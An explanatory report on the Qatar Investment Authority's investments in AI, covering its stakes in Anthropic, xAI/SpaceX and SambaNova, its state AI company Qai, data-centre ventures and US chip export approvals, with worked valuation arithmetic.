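# Qatar Investment Authority's stakes in AI companies and frontier labs

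## What is the Qatar Investment Authority, and why is it buying into AI?

The Qatar Investment Authority (QIA) is the sovereign wealth fund of Qatar, a small Gulf monarchy that earns most of its public revenue from natural gas. A sovereign wealth fund is a state-owned investment fund, and many are financed by oil or gas income. The state sets aside part of its income in good years, and the fund invests it in shares, bonds, property and whole companies so that later generations have a source of income besides gas. QIA's portfolio includes the London department store Harrods and stakes in Barclays and Glencore. Since September 2025, it has also bought shares in Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, in three consecutive funding rounds. Anthropic, like OpenAI and xAI, is a frontier lab, a company that trains the most capable general AI models.

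Sheikh Hamad bin Khalifa Al Thani, then the Amir (ruler) of Qatar, founded QIA in 2005. Its new money comes from budget surpluses, which depend on gas. Oil and gas account for roughly 80% of revenue in Qatar's recent budgets, according to *Qatar's Economic Trajectory Left Unchanged by Recent Attacks* by Mogielnicki, an analyst of Gulf economies. Mogielnicki found no hard rule for how much of a surplus goes to the fund. The government can also use surpluses to pay down debt or build up the central bank's reserves.

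QIA does not publish its total assets, so all figures for its size are outside estimates. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Stake Propels Qatar's $524 Billion Fund Deeper Into AI* (2025) uses an estimate from September 2025. Darasha, writing for the business news service Zawya, put the fund above $580 billion in June 2026, and some estimates for 2026 reach about $600 billion. Global SWF, a New York firm that tracks state investors, put QIA at $580 billion in November 2026. That made it the world's eighth-largest sovereign wealth fund in the ranking that appears in Universal Asset Owners' *The World's Largest Sovereign Wealth Funds (2026)* (2026). The increase from $524 billion could reflect rising markets, new money from the state or revised estimates, and outsiders cannot tell which.

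### Who decides

QIA ultimately answers to the Amir, now Sheikh Tamim bin Hamad Al Thani. QIA's *Santiago Principles Self-Assessment* (2025), a disclosure under the international governance code for sovereign wealth funds, describes how the fund is governed. QIA proposes an investment policy to the Supreme Council for Economic Affairs and Investment, which the Amir chairs, and carries it out once the council endorses it. The Amir appoints both the board and the chief executive. The board approves major transactions, and one of its committees deals only with investments in the United States. Mohammed Al-Sowaidi, chief executive since late 2024, runs the fund day to day. The chairman, Sheikh Bandar bin Mohammed bin Saoud Al Thani, is also governor of Qatar's central bank, according to The Peninsula's *Qatar Central Bank Governor meets with officials from global firms* (2026).

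Observers have long called QIA opaque. It has outside auditors, but its audited accounts and annual report go to the Supreme Council, not to the public, and it does not publish a full list of its holdings. Some observers also trace large spending decisions to the Amir and the prime minister personally, whether or not they sit on the board. In its self-assessment, QIA maintains that it invests on a "purely economic and financial basis without political considerations". That may well be true of most of its purchases, but outsiders have little way to check without published accounts or reasons for individual decisions. QIA has promised a new website for 2026 with more information on its asset allocation and investment process.

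### What QIA says it wants from AI

Al-Sowaidi told the Qatar Economic Forum in May 2025 that AI was "definitely at the centre of what we're focused on," Gulf Times (2025) reported. He argued that AI software could support growth by raising productivity while populations shrink in much of the world. He added that QIA had been buying into data centres for about ten years, hesitantly at first, and that the early purchases had become very valuable.

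The fund's press releases are more formulaic. When it put more money into Anthropic in February 2026, QIA (2026) spoke of "partnering with category-defining technology companies" and offering them "patient capital". The May announcement by QIA (2026) repeats the passage nearly word for word but adds "AI" to the list of sectors. When the fund bought into the AI chip company SambaNova in July, it cited a strategy of finding "high-potential growth-stage" investments, according to Zawya's *Qatar Investment Authority participates in SambaNova's $1bln Series E funding round*. A growth-stage company already has products and customers and needs capital to expand. Readers can learn from these stock phrases what kind of company QIA is looking for, but little about why it picked one lab over another.

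"Patient capital" comes from investors who can hold assets that are hard to sell. Shares in a private company are hard to sell, sometimes for years, and investors who accept this expect a higher return, known as the liquidity premium. A pension fund that has to pay benefits every month can hold only a limited amount of such assets. QIA says it has no short-term liabilities, and Al-Sowaidi told the same forum that a growing fund could hold assets for longer and collect such premiums, as Qatar News Agency's *QEF 2025* (2025) reports. A frontier lab that spends heavily now in the hope of large profits later suits this kind of investor.

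Besides earning returns, QIA has a mandate to support a competitive domestic economy and steady it in a crisis. It pursues these domestic aims in AI through Qai, the state AI company it owns. *Qatar launches Qai to power its global AI ambitions*, an announcement from Qatar's Government Communications Office, presents the company as a way to diversify the economy under Qatar National Vision 2030, the state's long-term development plan. QIA also pays venture capital firms to set up in Doha. In February 2026 it expanded that programme to $3 billion and brought in funds that specialise in AI, among other fields, with the aim of making Qatar a regional hub for venture investing, according to Qatar News Agency.

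The two aims therefore lead to different purchases. Non-controlling minority stakes in foreign AI companies serve the financial aim; neither of the 2026 Anthropic announcements mentions Qatar's economy. The venture capital programme, Qai, and Qai's data-centre venture with the Canadian investor Brookfield serve the national aim. In September 2026 the state also built this distinction into QIA's structure by moving its domestic companies, including Qai, into a new division named Doha Investment (Sergie, 2026, *Qatar Investment Authority consolidates domestic portfolio*).

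QIA's financial and national goals partly overlap. A stake in Anthropic diversifies Qatar's wealth, since its value does not depend on the price of gas, but it creates no industry or jobs in Doha. Money invested in Qai might create some, and QIA presumably wants a profit from it too. CFA Institute, the professional body for investment analysts, describes a dual mandate of financial returns and national goals as typical of sovereign wealth funds.

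### The $500 billion pledge to the United States

Most of the AI companies that QIA wants to invest in are American, and its largest public pledge is to invest in the United States. In May 2025, around the time of President Trump's visit to Doha, Al-Sowaidi committed the fund to investing an additional $500 billion there over ten years (Semafor, *Qatar Investment Authority to invest $500 billion in the US*, 2025). The pledge was part of a wider Qatari promise of $1.2 trillion in economic exchange with the United States.

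QIA's $500 billion US pledge sets no fixed share for AI, but Al-Sowaidi said a major portion would go to digitalisation and AI. Gulf News' *Qatar's wealth fund sees US spend doubling after $500 billion pledge* lists AI, data centres and health care as targets, and adds that the spending would fit Trump's agenda of bringing industry back to the United States. By late September 2025, QIA had joined funding rounds at Anthropic and xAI and started a data-centre venture with the investment firm Blue Owl. Bloomberg Law's *Blue Owl, xAI Bets Boost Qatar Fund's $500 Billion US Pledge* (2025) describes these deals as the first signs that QIA is following through on the pledge.

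The timing and the round number suggest that the pledge was political, despite what QIA writes about political considerations. Al-Sowaidi defended it by saying that the United States makes up 60% of the world's tradable markets, so most of the fund's money would naturally go there. That is a fair argument for investing heavily in America, but it does not explain why a fund that discloses so little announced a ten-year total in the week of a presidential visit.

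The sum is also hard to reconcile with QIA's spending. Five hundred billion dollars over ten years is $50 billion a year, but QIA spent $16.6 billion worldwide in 2025, according to a Global SWF count cited in EnterpriseAM's *PIF takes the sovereign investor crown*. Al-Sowaidi also spoke of at least doubling the fund's yearly American spending compared with the previous five or six years. Even if the entire 2025 total had gone to the United States, doubling it would give only about $33 billion. The real gap could be smaller, since a tracker's count may miss shares bought on exchanges and money given to outside managers. Still, the pledge is best taken as a statement of direction, made on the assumption of a great deal of new gas money.

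### What the war with Iran changed

Qatar was expanding its capacity to produce liquefied natural gas (LNG), which is gas chilled for shipping, and expected this to bring in roughly $30 billion more revenue a year. Al-Sowaidi said in 2025 that much of the additional surplus would go into savings for future generations. In the war of 2026, Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out for Qatar's LNG, at the end of February, and struck Ras Laffan, the world's largest LNG plant, in March. The strikes hit about 17% of the country's exports, and estimates of the damage ran to about $20 billion in lost revenue and up to five years of repairs, according to a Bloomberg report that Advisor Perspectives (2026) carried in June.

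The state's oil and gas revenue fell by about 97%, from $9.3 billion in the second quarter of 2025 to about $240 million in the second quarter of 2026 (Domat, 2026, *QIA Wants a Bigger Role at Home*). The International Monetary Fund expected the economy to shrink by 15.6%. The government told ministries to cut their budgets by up to 30%, according to LNG Journal (2026).

QIA's spending held up much better. It averaged $376 million a month in 2024, about $1.4 billion in 2025, and about $1.2 billion through May 2026, 14% below the 2025 level. By the end of September, the fund had spent $10.3 billion in nine months, or a little over $1.1 billion a month, which was about a sixth below the 2025 rate and three times the 2024 rate. All these figures are based on Global SWF's data. A few large deals can move such averages, so the war may not have caused the dip. Diego Lopez of Global SWF warned in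 June that many deals closed since February had probably been in preparation before the war. His warning carried less weight by the autumn, when Warner and Martin (2026), in *Qatar's wealth fund keeps spending as war slashes government revenue*, again found that the fund was buying.

At a CNN event in Doha in late October 2026, Al-Sowaidi said that the conflict had not altered the fund's investment pace, though a long one could raise risks for inflation, logistics and infrastructure. QIA remained active but selective, and the United States remained central to its strategy, according to Varghese (2026), in *QIA maintains investment pace, looks at long-term opportunities, says CEO*. The New York office would grow to around 40 to 45 people within three years. He also still spoke of preparing the fund for growing LNG revenue, which he called one of his main goals on taking the job, according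 to the Qatari daily Al Arab's report on the talk, *الرئيس التنفيذي لجهاز قطر للاستثمار* (2026). Given the figures above, his claim about the investment pace is slightly overstated, but the pace changed less than one would expect from the collapse in gas income.

This is because the fund can operate for some time on its existing assets. QIA reinvests its returns, and up to 2025 the government had never withdrawn money from it. Withdrawals require a decision by the Amir and are meant for emergencies. At a May 2026 conference, Finance Minister Ali Al-Kuwari said that the country was in "crisis mode" and that the fund was "there to assist if needed" (Milken Institute, 2026). He had said in April that Qatar could go six months without drawing on the fund. That period has passed, and Domat reported in December that a withdrawal would still be a first, since the state had other reserves and could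 borrow. The American pledge also still stood.

The war has so far hurt QIA's expected income more than its existing wealth. With $580 billion, the fund can keep buying minority stakes in AI companies without new gas money, but investing the promised $50 billion a year in America would be harder. QIA may also have to spend more at home on reconstruction and on supporting the economy, which its mandate requires in a crisis.

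### How a funding round works

QIA has bought its Anthropic shares in funding rounds, and what such a stake is worth depends on a few terms. In a funding round a private company creates new shares and sells them to investors. The rounds carry letters in order: Series F, then G, then H. Company and investors first agree on what the company is worth before the new money arrives, the pre-money valuation. Adding the money raised gives the post-money valuation:

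post-money valuation = pre-money valuation + money raised

The fraction of a company that an investor's new shares represent is the amount it paid divided by the post-money valuation. Anthropic's Series G raised $30 billion at a post-money valuation of $380 billion, so the new shares came to 30/380, or 7.9% of the company. Each $1 billion bought about 0.26%.

Everyone who already held shares now owns a smaller percentage, because there are more shares in total. This is dilution. An investor with 1% before Series G who bought nothing in it had 0.92% afterwards. The stake lost no value in the process, since 1% of $350 billion and 0.92% of $380 billion are both $3.5 billion. Series H then raised $65 billion at $965 billion post-money, which cut the same holding to about 0.86%. At the new price, however, it was worth some $8.3 billion. (The example leaves out shares that a company issues between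 rounds, for instance to its staff, which dilute investors further.)

To keep its percentage of a company, an investor has to buy the same percentage of each new round. Keeping a 1% stake through Series H would have cost $650 million. So when QIA announces that it has "increased its investment" in a company, it has bought more shares, but its percentage may have gone up or down.

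## What does it hold in frontier AI labs, and what is that worth?

QIA owns shares in Anthropic and, unless it has sold them, in SpaceX, which absorbed Elon Musk's AI company xAI in February 2026. QIA announced its Anthropic purchases without saying how much it invested in total, but the share prices are public, so anyone can calculate what each dollar invested is now worth.

### Three purchases in nine months

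On September 2, 2025, Anthropic announced a Series F round that raised $13 billion at a post-money valuation of $183 billion. Anthropic (2025) listed QIA among 19 "significant investors" other than the three firms that led the round. Bloomberg Law noted that Anthropic had previously ignored Middle Eastern sovereign wealth as a source of capital. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had defended the change of course in a memo to staff that July.

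QIA invested in Anthropic again in February 2026, when the company raised a $30 billion Series G at a post-money valuation of $380 billion, and in May, when it raised a $65 billion Series H at $965 billion.

The evidence for the third purchase is thinner than for the first two. The Series H announcement, as published by the Singaporean state investor GIC (2026), names Abu Dhabi's MGX and Singapore's Temasek among the significant investors, but not QIA. *Anthropic stock*, a page from Forge, a marketplace for private shares, lists QIA under Series F and G but not H. The remaining evidence is QIA's own announcement, which Darasha and others reported. There is little reason to doubt it, but QIA may well have taken a smaller part of this round than of the earlier ones.

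Some reports also overstate how long QIA has invested in Anthropic. In Entarabi's *Qatar Investment Authority increases its investment in Anthropic*, QIA describes the Series H purchase as a sign of commitment "for the third consecutive year". QIA made its first purchase in September 2025 and its third in May 2026, less than nine months later. It may have meant "third consecutive round", which would be correct.

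None of the announcements disclose how much QIA invested. Anthropic's Series F statement gives no individual sums, and neither does the Qatari state news agency's report, which The Peninsula published as *QIA participates in Anthropic's Series F fundraise of $13bn* (2025). If the 22 investors Anthropic named had split the $13 billion evenly, each would have invested a little under $600 million. Lead investors usually take more than the others, so QIA's share may have been smaller, though it could also have been larger.

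QIA probably invested less in Anthropic than GIC did, since GIC co-led two of the three rounds and QIA led none. GIC put more than $4.5 billion into those rounds, according to a Bloomberg report cited in EconoTimes' *GIC Plans to Stay Invested in Anthropic After Nasdaq IPO* (2026). The fund manager Baillie Gifford invested roughly $1.5 billion before the listing, according to a Reuters story that Ya Libnan carried as *Anthropic clinches biggest IPO ever with $81 billion offering* (2026).

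### The IPO of November 2026

Anthropic priced its IPO on November 18 at $83 a share, above its initial range of $70 to $78. The sale of 980 million shares raised $81.31 billion by Reuters' count, and Anthropic sold another $26 billion of stock privately at the same price. The banks that ran the sale then used their option to buy 147 million more shares.

At $83 a share, Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion on a fully diluted basis, which includes shares it has not issued but may have to, for instance when employees exercise stock options. About 13.4 billion shares existed after the sale, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026), and at $83 they were worth $1.1 trillion. The larger figure is the right one to compare with the valuations of the funding rounds, which normally also count unissued shares.

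Anthropic's stock opened at $111.50 on November 19 and closed its first day at $97.17. It closed the next day at $88.91, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), or $88.30, according to MarketWatch. By either figure, the value of QIA's holding fell more than 8% between the two closes.

QIA did not take part in the private sale. Zinner names the sale's seven buyers, all chip or cloud companies: Google, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and TSMC Partners. Underwriters do not normally publish who received shares in an IPO, so it is harder to establish whether QIA bought any in this one.

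Much of the rise in Anthropic's value came from revenue growth. Its run-rate revenue, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, was just over $5 billion in August 2025, $47 billion in May 2026 and $81 billion at the end of October. Investors paid prices that valued Anthropic at about 36 times run-rate revenue in Series F, 20 times in Series H and 18 times in the IPO. QIA paid the lowest price per share in September 2025 but the highest price for each dollar of revenue, and its investment gained value because revenue grew about sixteenfold. It is still unclear whether profits will follow. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026, and it has committed to spending nearly $900 billion on computing.

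### What $100 million became

Suppose QIA put $100 million into Series F. The sum is invented, but the result scales to any other.

The $100 million invested at Series F would be worth less than $820 million at the IPO. Anthropic's value rose 8.2 times between the two dates, from $183 billion to $1.5 trillion, but part of that increase was about $202 billion in cash from new investors, which brought no gain to existing shareholders: $30 billion in Series G, $65 billion in Series H, and $107 billion in the IPO and the private sale.

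To leave it out, one divides the pre-money valuation at each step by the post-money valuation of the step before:

Series F to Series G: ($380bn − $30bn) / $183bn = 1.91

Series G to Series H: ($965bn − $65bn) / $380bn = 2.37

Series H to IPO: ($1,500bn − $107bn) / $965bn = 1.44

Multiplied together, these give about 6.5, or $650 million.

Share prices give a better answer because they also reflect shares that Anthropic issued outside the rounds. Forge lists Series F at $140.97 a share, Series G at $259.14 and Series H at $589.01. Anthropic appears to have split its stock after Series H, giving ten new shares for each old one, so the IPO price of $83 can't be compared directly with these. Amazon holds notes, which are loans that convert into stock at a fixed price, and their terms point to the split. Forge lists share issues at $20.93 and $50.48 that match these notes, whereas the IPO filing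 has them converting at about $2.09 and $5.05, according to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026). The total number of shares is also consistent with a split, since a value of $965 billion at $589.01 a share implies 1.6 billion shares, and $1.5 trillion at $83 implies 18 billion.

After a ten-for-one split, the Series F price becomes $14.10. The $100 million bought about 709,000 shares, which became 7.09 million after the split. At the IPO price, they were worth $589 million, or 5.9 times the original investment.

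| Round | Price paid | Adjusted for the split | $100 million at the IPO price ($83) | At the close on November 20 ($88.91) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Series F, September 2025 | $140.97 | $14.10 | $589 million | $631 million |
| Series G, February 2026 | $259.14 | $25.91 | $320 million | $343 million |
| Series H, May 2026 | $589.01 | $58.90 | $141 million | $151 million |

The difference between 6.5 and 5.9 most likely comes from stock that Anthropic issued or set aside for its staff between the rounds, and partly from the rounding in "$1.5 trillion". The lower figure is still an estimate that assumes QIA paid the round's standard price, that each of its shares became one ordinary share before the split, and that it has sold nothing.

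QIA's overall return depends on how it divided its money among the three rounds. Equal sums in each would have grown 3.5 times by the IPO. GIC's holding was worth about $15 billion at the IPO price, at most 3.3 times what it had paid, which is consistent with the table. If Series F was split evenly, as assumed earlier, QIA's $600 million would have become about $3.5 billion. That is a very good return, but only 0.6% of a $580 billion fund. QIA's stake would have to be several times larger for Anthropic's share price to noticeably affect Qatar's wealth.

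### What QIA has to disclose, and when it can sell

A company that lists in the United States has to publish a prospectus with a table of its large shareholders. *Anthropic IPO & Cap Table* (Negi, 2026) explains that the table covers directors, officers and anyone with 5% or more. The public knows from this table that Amazon had 14.6% of Anthropic after the offering and Google had 13.4%. At $83 a share, the two stakes were together worth over $300 billion, according to *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

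For a smaller investor, absence from such a table shows only that it holds less than 5% of a class of stock, which at Anthropic could still be worth billions of dollars. Anthropic has two main classes, Class A with votes and Class N without. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the holders of Class N as mostly strategic business partners, so QIA, a financial investor, presumably has Class A. There were about 7.73 billion Class A shares after the offering, so 5% of the class would be about 387 million shares, worth $32 billion at the IPO price. Even GIC's $15 billion, if it is all in Class A, comes to only 2.3%.

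More detail could come from Form 13F, a quarterly report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American market regulator, in which large investment managers list their holdings of US-listed shares. Managers must file once they hold $100 million of such shares, and the requirement can extend to foreign managers; the Norwegian and Saudi state funds both file. Filers report how many shares they hold in each company, however small the percentage. The form does not cover private companies, so it could not have shown QIA's Anthropic stake before November 2026. If QIA reports the stake on a 13F, it will first appear in the report for the last quarter of 2026, due in mid-February 2027. A manager can ask the SEC to keep a position confidential for a time, and the form does not give the price paid. But with a share count and the prices in the table above, outsiders could narrow down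 what QIA spent.

QIA probably cannot sell yet. Before an IPO, existing shareholders usually agree to a lock-up, a period in which they may not sell, so that heavy selling does not push down the price. Anthropic's lock-up and similar agreements cover about 15.5 billion shares, including shares Anthropic may still have to issue. That is nearly all the shares outside the public offering, so QIA's are almost certainly included. On the first trading day, only certain staff, former staff and directors could sell, up to a total of 315 million shares.

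The rest can be sold in stages. MarketWatch lists up to 303 million shares on December 15, another 303 million on January 5, and 353 million each on January 19 and February 2. A further 1.7 billion follow shortly after Anthropic reports its 2026 results, and the remainder over the following year. QIA therefore probably cannot sell any shares before December 15, and it may have to wait much longer to sell most of its stake. GIC has said it will stay invested, and QIA, which advertises its patient capital, has good reason to do the same. But QIA's gain is unrealized until it sells, and the releases could depress the share price.

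Amazon could dilute QIA further by converting the rest of its notes. That would raise Amazon's stake to 23.8%, according to Technopolis News, and cut every other shareholder's percentage by about a tenth. The stock price may already reflect this, since the filing disclosed it.

### From xAI to SpaceX

QIA also invested in xAI, which named the fund among the investors in its $6 billion Series C in December 2024, nine months before QIA first invested in Anthropic. xAI named it again in its $20 billion Series E in January 2026. Like Anthropic, xAI listed its investors without saying how much each put in.

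QIA also gained a stake in xAI through an earlier investment in Twitter. In 2022 its subsidiary Qatar Holding committed $375 million to Musk's purchase of the company. That sum is public because Twitter was listed and Musk had to disclose his financing to the SEC. In March 2025 xAI bought Twitter, by then renamed X, with its own shares, so X's investors became xAI shareholders.

In February 2026, SpaceX, Musk's rocket and satellite company, bought xAI, again for shares. The deal valued xAI at $250 billion and SpaceX at $1 trillion. If QIA kept its stake, its xAI shares became shares in a combined company where xAI made up a fifth of the value. SpaceX went public in June and raised $75 billion, or $86.25 billion after the underwriters bought additional shares, according to EconoTimes.

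The merger makes the xAI investment harder to judge than the one in Anthropic, because a single stock price now covers rockets, satellite internet and AI, and doesn't show how the lab alone is doing. But because SpaceX listed earlier, a 13F could have shown a SpaceX stake as early as August 2026, half a year before one could show a stake in Anthropic.

### OpenAI

It is less clear whether QIA holds a stake in OpenAI. In June 2026 Darasha named Anthropic, Databricks, Ayar Labs, WHOOP and Plata as examples of the fund's technology investments, but not OpenAI. The list also left out xAI, so the omission is only weak evidence that QIA has no stake in OpenAI. OpenAI is still private and does not have to publish its shareholder register. It may list as early as 2027, and its prospectus would then have to include the same kind of table, with the same 5% threshold.

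## What else does it own in AI, from chips to data centres?

QIA also owns shares in companies that supply AI labs and their customers, and it is trying to become a supplier itself through Qai. The largest sums in its AI announcements are for data centres, most of which have not been built yet.

### SambaNova and other company stakes

In July 2026 QIA joined a $1 billion Series E round at SambaNova, an American company that designs AI chips and sells them to businesses, cloud providers and AI labs in complete systems with its own software. The systems are for inference, which means running a finished model to answer users' requests. General Atlantic, Seligman Ventures, T. Rowe Price and Capital Group also invested, according to Gulf Times' *QIA participates in SambaNova's $1bn Series E funding round* (2026).

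Besides its usual interest in growth-stage companies, QIA cited "differentiated technology" and "strong commercial momentum". It had already invested in SambaNova's previous round, in February, and the company's valuation rose from $2 billion to $11 billion between the two. If both figures are post-money, the shares QIA bought in February were worth five times as much by July:

($11bn − $1bn) / $2bn = 5

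Anthropic's share price did not quite double over a similar period, between Series F and Series G. However, QIA's gain on SambaNova is much less certain, because Anthropic's shares now trade on an exchange, while SambaNova's price comes from a private deal in which QIA was one of the buyers. The announcement attributes the jump to demand for AI infrastructure but includes no revenue figures that would let outsiders judge that explanation.

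QIA did not disclose how much it paid. If the five named investors had split the whole round equally, each would have paid $200 million. Others also took part, so the average was lower, though QIA may have paid more than the average.

QIA's stake in SambaNova, a chip company, spreads the fund's risk somewhat, because SambaNova can do well whichever lab has the best model. The stake offers less protection against a fall in overall demand for AI, which would hurt chip makers, labs and data-centre owners together.

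Besides SambaNova, QIA's AI holdings include two companies on Darasha's list, Databricks, which sells software for managing data and building AI on it, and Ayar Labs, which uses light to move data between chips. The press has also reported stakes in Cresta, Instabase, Applied Intuition and Builder.ai. Builder.ai, a British start-up that promised to make app development easier with AI, failed in 2025. If QIA still held its shares then, it probably lost most or all of that investment, and the loss would have to be counted against its gain on Anthropic. Outsiders cannot calculate QIA's overall return from AI because the fund does not publish results for each company.

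### Qai

QIA said on December 8, 2025, that it was setting up a national AI company, Qai, Reuters reported. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia already had such companies. Abdulla Al-Misnad chairs Qai and, by November 2026, was also its managing director. Saad Sabah al-Kuwari is its chief operating officer.

At its launch, Qai said it would develop, operate and invest in AI infrastructure for public bodies and companies in Qatar, the wider Middle East and North Africa, and other markets. In practice, this means filling data centres with AI chips and selling access to them. A more recent description adds "proprietary platforms", presumably its own software. Neither description mentions training a frontier model, so Qai looks more like a cloud company than a competitor to Anthropic. It could even rent computing power to frontier labs.

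Owning Qai gives QIA more control and more responsibility than a minority stake in a lab does. QIA can decline to put more money into Anthropic and accept some dilution, since Anthropic can ask dozens of other investors. If Qai needs more money, QIA has to provide it, find a partner or let the project stall. As the parent company, QIA can replace Qai's managers and change its plans, which it can't do at Anthropic, but it is also responsible for finding sites, power, chips and customers.

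Qai has no share price, so its performance is also harder to judge than that of Anthropic, which has one and publishes accounts. Some of Qai's customers may be Qatari ministries or state companies, whose payments would partly be transfers of public money within the state. Such customers could help Qai get started, but revenue from foreign companies would be better evidence that it can compete. Cuts to ministry budgets since the war may also make domestic customers harder to find.

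### The $20 billion venture with Brookfield

On December 9, 2025, the day after QIA unveiled Qai, Qai and Brookfield announced a $20 billion joint venture for AI infrastructure. Brookfield (2025) wrote that both partners would contribute capital and operating expertise. The Qatari government is to provide "strategic support" for investment in skills and the supply chain.

The announcement does not break down the $20 billion by partner, or into the partners' own money and loans. As a hypothetical example, if the partners borrowed nothing and paid half each, Qai would need $10 billion, almost as much as QIA spent worldwide in the first nine months of 2026. If they instead borrowed 60% and divided the rest equally, Qai would need $4 billion. Data-centre developers commonly borrow much of the cost, so the amount QIA has to find may be far below $20 billion.

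Brookfield plans to invest its part through the Brookfield Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Fund. It manages money for pension plans, insurers, sovereign wealth funds and other clients, who would probably supply much of its contribution. The wider programme is meant to bring together up to $100 billion of investment worldwide, and the Qatari venture at its full size would make up a fifth of that.

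The main project in Qatar is an Integrated Compute Center, which is meant to give customers across the region access to high-performance computing. The announcement gave no site, power capacity or opening date, and neither partner appears to have announced since then that construction has started. For projects abroad, the partners said only that they would "explore opportunities" in "select international markets", without naming any.

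The $20 billion is the size the partners want the venture to reach, not an amount they have spent or committed. Developers usually make a binding commitment to pay for a particular project only once they have permits, power and a customer.

Brookfield still seems serious about the venture. In October 2026 it was preparing to open an office in Doha, building on its partnership with Qai, according to a Bloomberg story carried by La República, *Brookfield abrirá una oficina en Doha para ampliar su fuerte presencia* (2026).

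### A data centre at a British power station

The venture's most detailed plan so far is in England. On November 3, 2026, Drax, which runs Britain's largest power station, announced that it would develop a data centre on the site with Brookfield and Radiant, an AI infrastructure company that Brookfield backs. The Brookfield-Qai venture would provide investment capital. Drax described three phases:

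| Phase | Planned capacity | Planned date | Source of power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Up to 100 megawatts (MW) | From early 2028 | National grid |
| 2 | Another 500 MW | 2028 to 2031 | Drax's own generators |
| 3 | Not specified | After 2031 | Drax's own generators |

The whole site could exceed 1,000 MW. Brookfield estimates the total investment at more than £20 billion, including chips, with £2.5 billion for the first phase. Stan (2026), in *Drax plans a £20B AI data centre at Britain's largest power station*, converted the £20 billion to $26.8 billion. That is more than the entire $20 billion venture, which is also supposed to build in Qatar. The full British project would need other investors, loans on top of the $20 billion, or a larger venture.

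At the same exchange rate, the first phase would cost about $3.4 billion, or a sixth of the venture's announced $20 billion. At that cost per megawatt, the full amount would pay for about 600 MW.

The partners may not spend any of this money. Before the first phase can be built, Drax needs planning permission, regulatory approvals and a grid connection on suitable terms, and the partners need a tenant. Each partner then has to make a final investment decision. Radiant intends to sign up large customers before construction begins. When Drax announced the plan, it was preparing its planning application and expected a public consultation to begin that month.

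The second phase also depends on the British government. Drax's subsidy contract for electricity from wood pellets runs from April 2027 to March 2031. It lets Drax ask to divert up to 500 MW to a data centre, but the government and the state-owned company that manages such contracts have to agree. They will consider the cost to consumers, energy security and sustainability. Sustainability could be contentious because Drax calls its wood-fired power renewable, while analysts call the plant Britain's largest emitter of carbon dioxide, Stan reported.

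A British minister welcomed "this investment from Qatar and Brookfield" on the day of the announcement, although the partners had not yet made a final decision to invest.

The division of work at Drax also makes Qai look more like a financial investor than an operator. Radiant would design the data centre and find customers, while Drax would provide the land and manage the power. Al-Misnad called the project part of Qai's international strategy and said Radiant and Drax would deliver it. Qai may learn from experienced developers, and QIA may earn a good return. But most of the jobs would be in Yorkshire, so the project would do less for Qatar's economy than a data centre in Doha would.

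QIA can also invest in data centres without involving Qai. Press reports put its September 2025 venture with Blue Owl at about $3 billion. Blue Owl has its own data-centre business, so QIA can leave it much of the work of choosing and running sites.

### What Qai has running, and which chips it can buy

Qai's first known deployment in Qatar is in a data centre owned by MEEZA, a Qatari operator. Gulf Times' *Qai, MEEZA to deliver advanced AI infrastructure services* (2026) reported that Qai was installing AI chips there in October 2026. MEEZA supplies the power and handles operations, monitoring and maintenance. Qai sells the computing to businesses that want to keep their data in Qatar and under Qatari law.

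Al-Kuwari said renting space would allow Qai to "quickly begin serving enterprises" that want to use AI. Renting also limited which chips Qai could install. Latest-generation chips are promised in the announcement, but al-Kuwari described them more cautiously as the most advanced ones "compatible with the data centre infrastructure". Newer AI chips often need more power and cooling than older buildings can provide.

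The announcement does not give the number of chips, the power capacity or a start date, and it calls the project an "initial deployment". It does not mention Brookfield, so it is not evidence that the joint venture has begun building in Qatar.

Qai needs US permission to grow much larger, because American companies require a government licence to export the most advanced AI chips to Qatar. QIA's shares in SambaNova do not change that. On November 23, 2026, the United States agreed to authorise exports of up to 300,000 advanced chips to Qatar through 2028. Up to 100,000 are for Qai and up to 200,000 are for American-operated data centres there, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026).

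"SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", and the department calls Qai Qatar's "national Super Intelligence company", though Qai's known business so far is computing infrastructure.

The agreement sets conditions for entering the data centres and for using the chips remotely. Operators must also check who their customers are, and the department's Bureau of Industry and Security will monitor compliance. Whether such safeguards are enough is part of the wider argument about Gulf data centres.

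The figures are upper limits. The department did not announce any deliveries, name a chip maker or say that Qai had placed an order. It values the exports at "tens of billions of dollars". If that means at least $20 billion for all 300,000 chips, and every buyer pays the same average price, Qai would pay about $6.7 billion or more for its third.

Assuming 2 kilowatts per chip, including its share of servers and cooling, 100,000 chips would use about 200 MW, twice the capacity of the first phase at Drax. Consumption varies between chips, but Qai would probably need one or more large new sites to house them, and the Integrated Compute Center could be one. If Qai wants to use its full allowance by the end of 2028, it probably has to start building in 2027.

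The other 200,000 chips would add computing capacity in Qatar that Qai would not control. *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips Combined* (2026), a Dow Jones report published by Morningstar, describes the data centres as owned by American companies. But the department requires only that American companies operate them, so QIA might still own part of the buildings.

The department also linked the agreement to Qatar's $1.2 trillion promise of 2025, but did not make the chips conditional on any particular investment. The link gives QIA a reason to keep buying American assets that has little to do with their returns, because Qatar's AI plans depend on the goodwill of the government that issues the licences.

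### Doha Investment

Qai now belongs to Doha Investment, QIA's new division for domestic companies, as Drax confirmed in a November announcement. Prime Minister Sheikh Mohammed bin Abdulrahman Al Thani announced the division in New York on September 20, 2026, according to The Peninsula's *Qatar launches Doha Investment to accelerate next phase of economic growth* (2026). The division will hold more than 40 companies, including Qatar Airways and Qatar National Bank, Sergie reported.

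The move kept Qai within QIA but may change how the company gets money. Doha Investment is supposed to attract foreign capital and involve private businesses more in the economy. It also plans to build new companies in fields such as advanced manufacturing and health care, and Qai may have to compete with them for funds.

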